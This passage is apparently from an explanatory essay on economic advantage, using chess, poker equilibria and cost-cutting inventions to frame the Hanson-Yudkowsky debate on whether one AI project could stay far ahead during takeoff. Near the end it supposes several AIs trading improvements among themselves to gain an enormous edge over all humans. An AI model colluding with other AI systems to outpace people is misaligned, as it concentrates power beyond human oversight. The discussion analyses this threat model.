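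Some problems persist because two parts of a system are broken at once. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, researchers want citations and their funders want prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring neither won't happen. A researcher who cares only about saving lives can't find anyone to pay for the project, and a funder with the same motive can't find anyone to do it. A superintelligence with its own money could both fund the project and carry it out. It would still need other people's cooperation if the project required trial patients or a regulator's approval.

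Solving such a problem may not make the agent rich. When standard light therapy failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, Yudkowsky hung about 130 bright bulbs around their apartment, and her depression mostly went away. He estimated that stronger lighting, if it worked generally, might help 9 million Americans for around $1,000 each. But he didn't expect to make a fortune from the idea, because he would still have to get doctors to accept the treatment and patients to pay for it. One person's recovery is also weak evidence that the treatment works. When no market price corrects mistakes, a capable agent has more to improve, but it may also lack the easiest way to collect a reward.

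### Chess and poker

A chess player can beat the same opponent a thousand times without the next game becoming harder to win. The opponent sees every move, but seeing what the stronger player does in one position doesn't give them the ability to find good moves in new positions. In a market, other traders can infer from a large share purchase that the share is probably worth more, and they can use that information without understanding how the buyer worked it out.

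In a comment on a post at Econlib (2013), a reader put cheap chess programs at a rating above 3000 and the greatest human players at around 2800. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76 percent against the weaker player, and one with an 800-point lead about 99 percent. Chess programs have become much stronger since then, and people haven't caught up by studying their games. Rival programs have caught up with the leading ones because their developers can use the same methods, so no single program has kept its whole lead.

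A chess program's owner can't keep making money by betting on it, even though the program keeps its skill. Once everyone knows that the program will beat the world champion, nobody will bet on the champion at even odds.

Poker sets a stricter limit, even for a perfect player. Suppose two players each put 50 cents into a pot. One of them, the bettor, receives a hand that is equally likely to be certain to win or certain to lose, and can then bet another dollar. The opponent can't see the hand and must either match the bet or give up the pot. The bettor should always bet with a winning hand, and should bluff with half of the losing ones. These are the bettor's average takings, after subtracting any bet lost to the opponent:

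| Bettor's choice with losing hands | Opponent always matches the bet | Opponent always gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff half the time | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Never bluff | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Always bluff | $0.50 | $1.00 |

In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs half the time and the opponent matches half of all bets. Matching at that rate limits the bettor to 75 cents on average, whatever the bettor does. If the players swap roles after every hand, someone who plays the equilibrium strategy in both roles can't lose on average. A superintelligence therefore couldn't win money in the long run from a person who had memorised that strategy for this small game.

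To win more, a player has to exploit mistakes. Against someone who matches every bet, the bettor should stop bluffing, which earns a dollar a hand. Once the opponent notices and starts folding, the bettor's winnings fall to 50 cents a hand. A better player might see the change coming and switch first. In full poker, the equilibrium strategy also profits from some mistakes without changing, because some ways of playing a hand lose money against any good player.

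Opponents can end these profits by learning to play well or by quitting, much as uninformed customers leave a market when the spread gets too wide. The guarantee against losing holds only in two-player games. With three or more players, the choices of two can hurt a third who plays an equilibrium strategy. Financial markets have many participants, so they have neither this guarantee nor such a clear limit on what a skilled player could win.

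### Making something new

In a market where one trader's gain is another's loss, the winners can't take more than the losers give up. Production has no such limit. Suppose companies make 100 million units of a product each year at a cost of $10 each, and one company discovers how to make them for $6. If every company used the new method, together they would save $400 million a year. If the company that discovered it could charge the others $3.90 a unit to use it, it would earn up to $390 million a year in fees, and the others would still save 10 cents a unit.

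An inventor rarely keeps that much. Whitney and his partners planned to do all the ginning themselves, buying raw cotton and selling it cleaned. Hirshleifer notes that cotton production would have grown much less if Whitney had got the terms he wanted. Copying reduced Whitney's reward and spread the gin's benefits to others, just as traders who copy a strategy reduce its profit and make prices more accurate.

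The size of the lead a company can keep depends on how fast it improves and how long rivals take to copy it. If it cuts its costs by 10 percent a year and rivals copy each improvement two years later, its costs stay 19 percent below theirs. If it cuts them by 30 percent a year and rivals still take two years to copy, its costs stay 51 percent below theirs.

### Could one AI project stay ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else. He wrote that this would be fast and local, and the passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the timescale as weeks or hours instead of years or decades.

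Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It builds tools that help it build better tools, keeps most of them secret, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's research team, which publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart intended these tools to help people build better ones. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, while his ideas spread. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

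He listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be smaller when information leaks, competitors share technical standards, companies need supplies from each other, or antitrust authorities step in. They tend to be larger when a few crucial choices determine quality or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky agreed with the list, but thought it should include how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. An AI that is good at research can improve the next AI, which was his main reason for expecting AI to turn out differently from Engelbart's tools.

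In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), written after he and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, Hanson argued that latecomers to farming and industry gained a great deal because they could copy the leaders. He said chimpanzees gained almost nothing from human advances because they couldn't copy humans. He attributed the human advantage mainly to culture, which lets people build up knowledge and pass it on. Yudkowsky saw that advantage as evidence that a better-designed mind can have enormous effects.

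Hanson's question was whether a few powerful insights into the general design of minds remained undiscovered. He thought such insights were rare, because most innovation consists of many small improvements and AI's successes had depended heavily on cheaper hardware and more data. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found it more plausible that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve at many things, even if the resulting AI was extremely complicated. In the Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, because self-reinforcing processes eventually slow down. That is a good reason to doubt endless acceleration, but one project could still get far ahead before the process slows.

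Language models don't clearly settle the argument. Their developers combined a fairly simple design with much more computing power and many small improvements, so each side can point to something it expected. A few insights could also spread quickly, in which case Yudkowsky would be right about the insights and Hanson about the competition.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of improvement matters so much. Suppose the leader's useful output doubles at a steady rate and rivals reach each level after a fixed delay.

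| Leader's output doubles every | Leader's advantage if rivals are one month behind | Leader's advantage if rivals are six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| One month | 2 times | 64 times |
| One week | 20 times | about 70 million times |

Nothing physical could double weekly for six months without running short of chips, power or materials, so the last figure is not a forecast. But a delay that hardly matters at today's rates of economic growth could become decisive if progress sped up enough. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which a computer runs simulated human researchers at a million times normal speed. They would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Experiments and factories wouldn't speed up by as much, so the practical lead would be smaller.

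Hanson's case is stronger if the leader still depends on other companies. He thinks people tend to underestimate how much even advanced producers will need each other in the future. A project that has to buy chips, electricity and specialised parts must share some of its gains with suppliers, who can also sell to its rivals. Yudkowsky expects automation to reduce this dependence. He also thinks improvements to one AI may be hard to use in another with a very different design, so a leaked discovery might help rival AI projects less than a leaked machine design helps rival factories.

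Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it is slow enough, competition may decide who benefits. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as a world shaped mostly by ordinary political and economic competition, with no single party in control. But competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect anybody else. Yudkowsky pointed out that several AIs could keep up with each other by trading improvements that people couldn't apply to their own brains. The group could then have an enormous edge over everyone outside it, even though no single AI would have a large edge over the others.

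Governments could also intervene. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. Nationalising it would stop the company from using its lead to dominate others, but would give that lead to the government. To restore competition, the government would have to share the technology or slow the project before the lead became too large to close.
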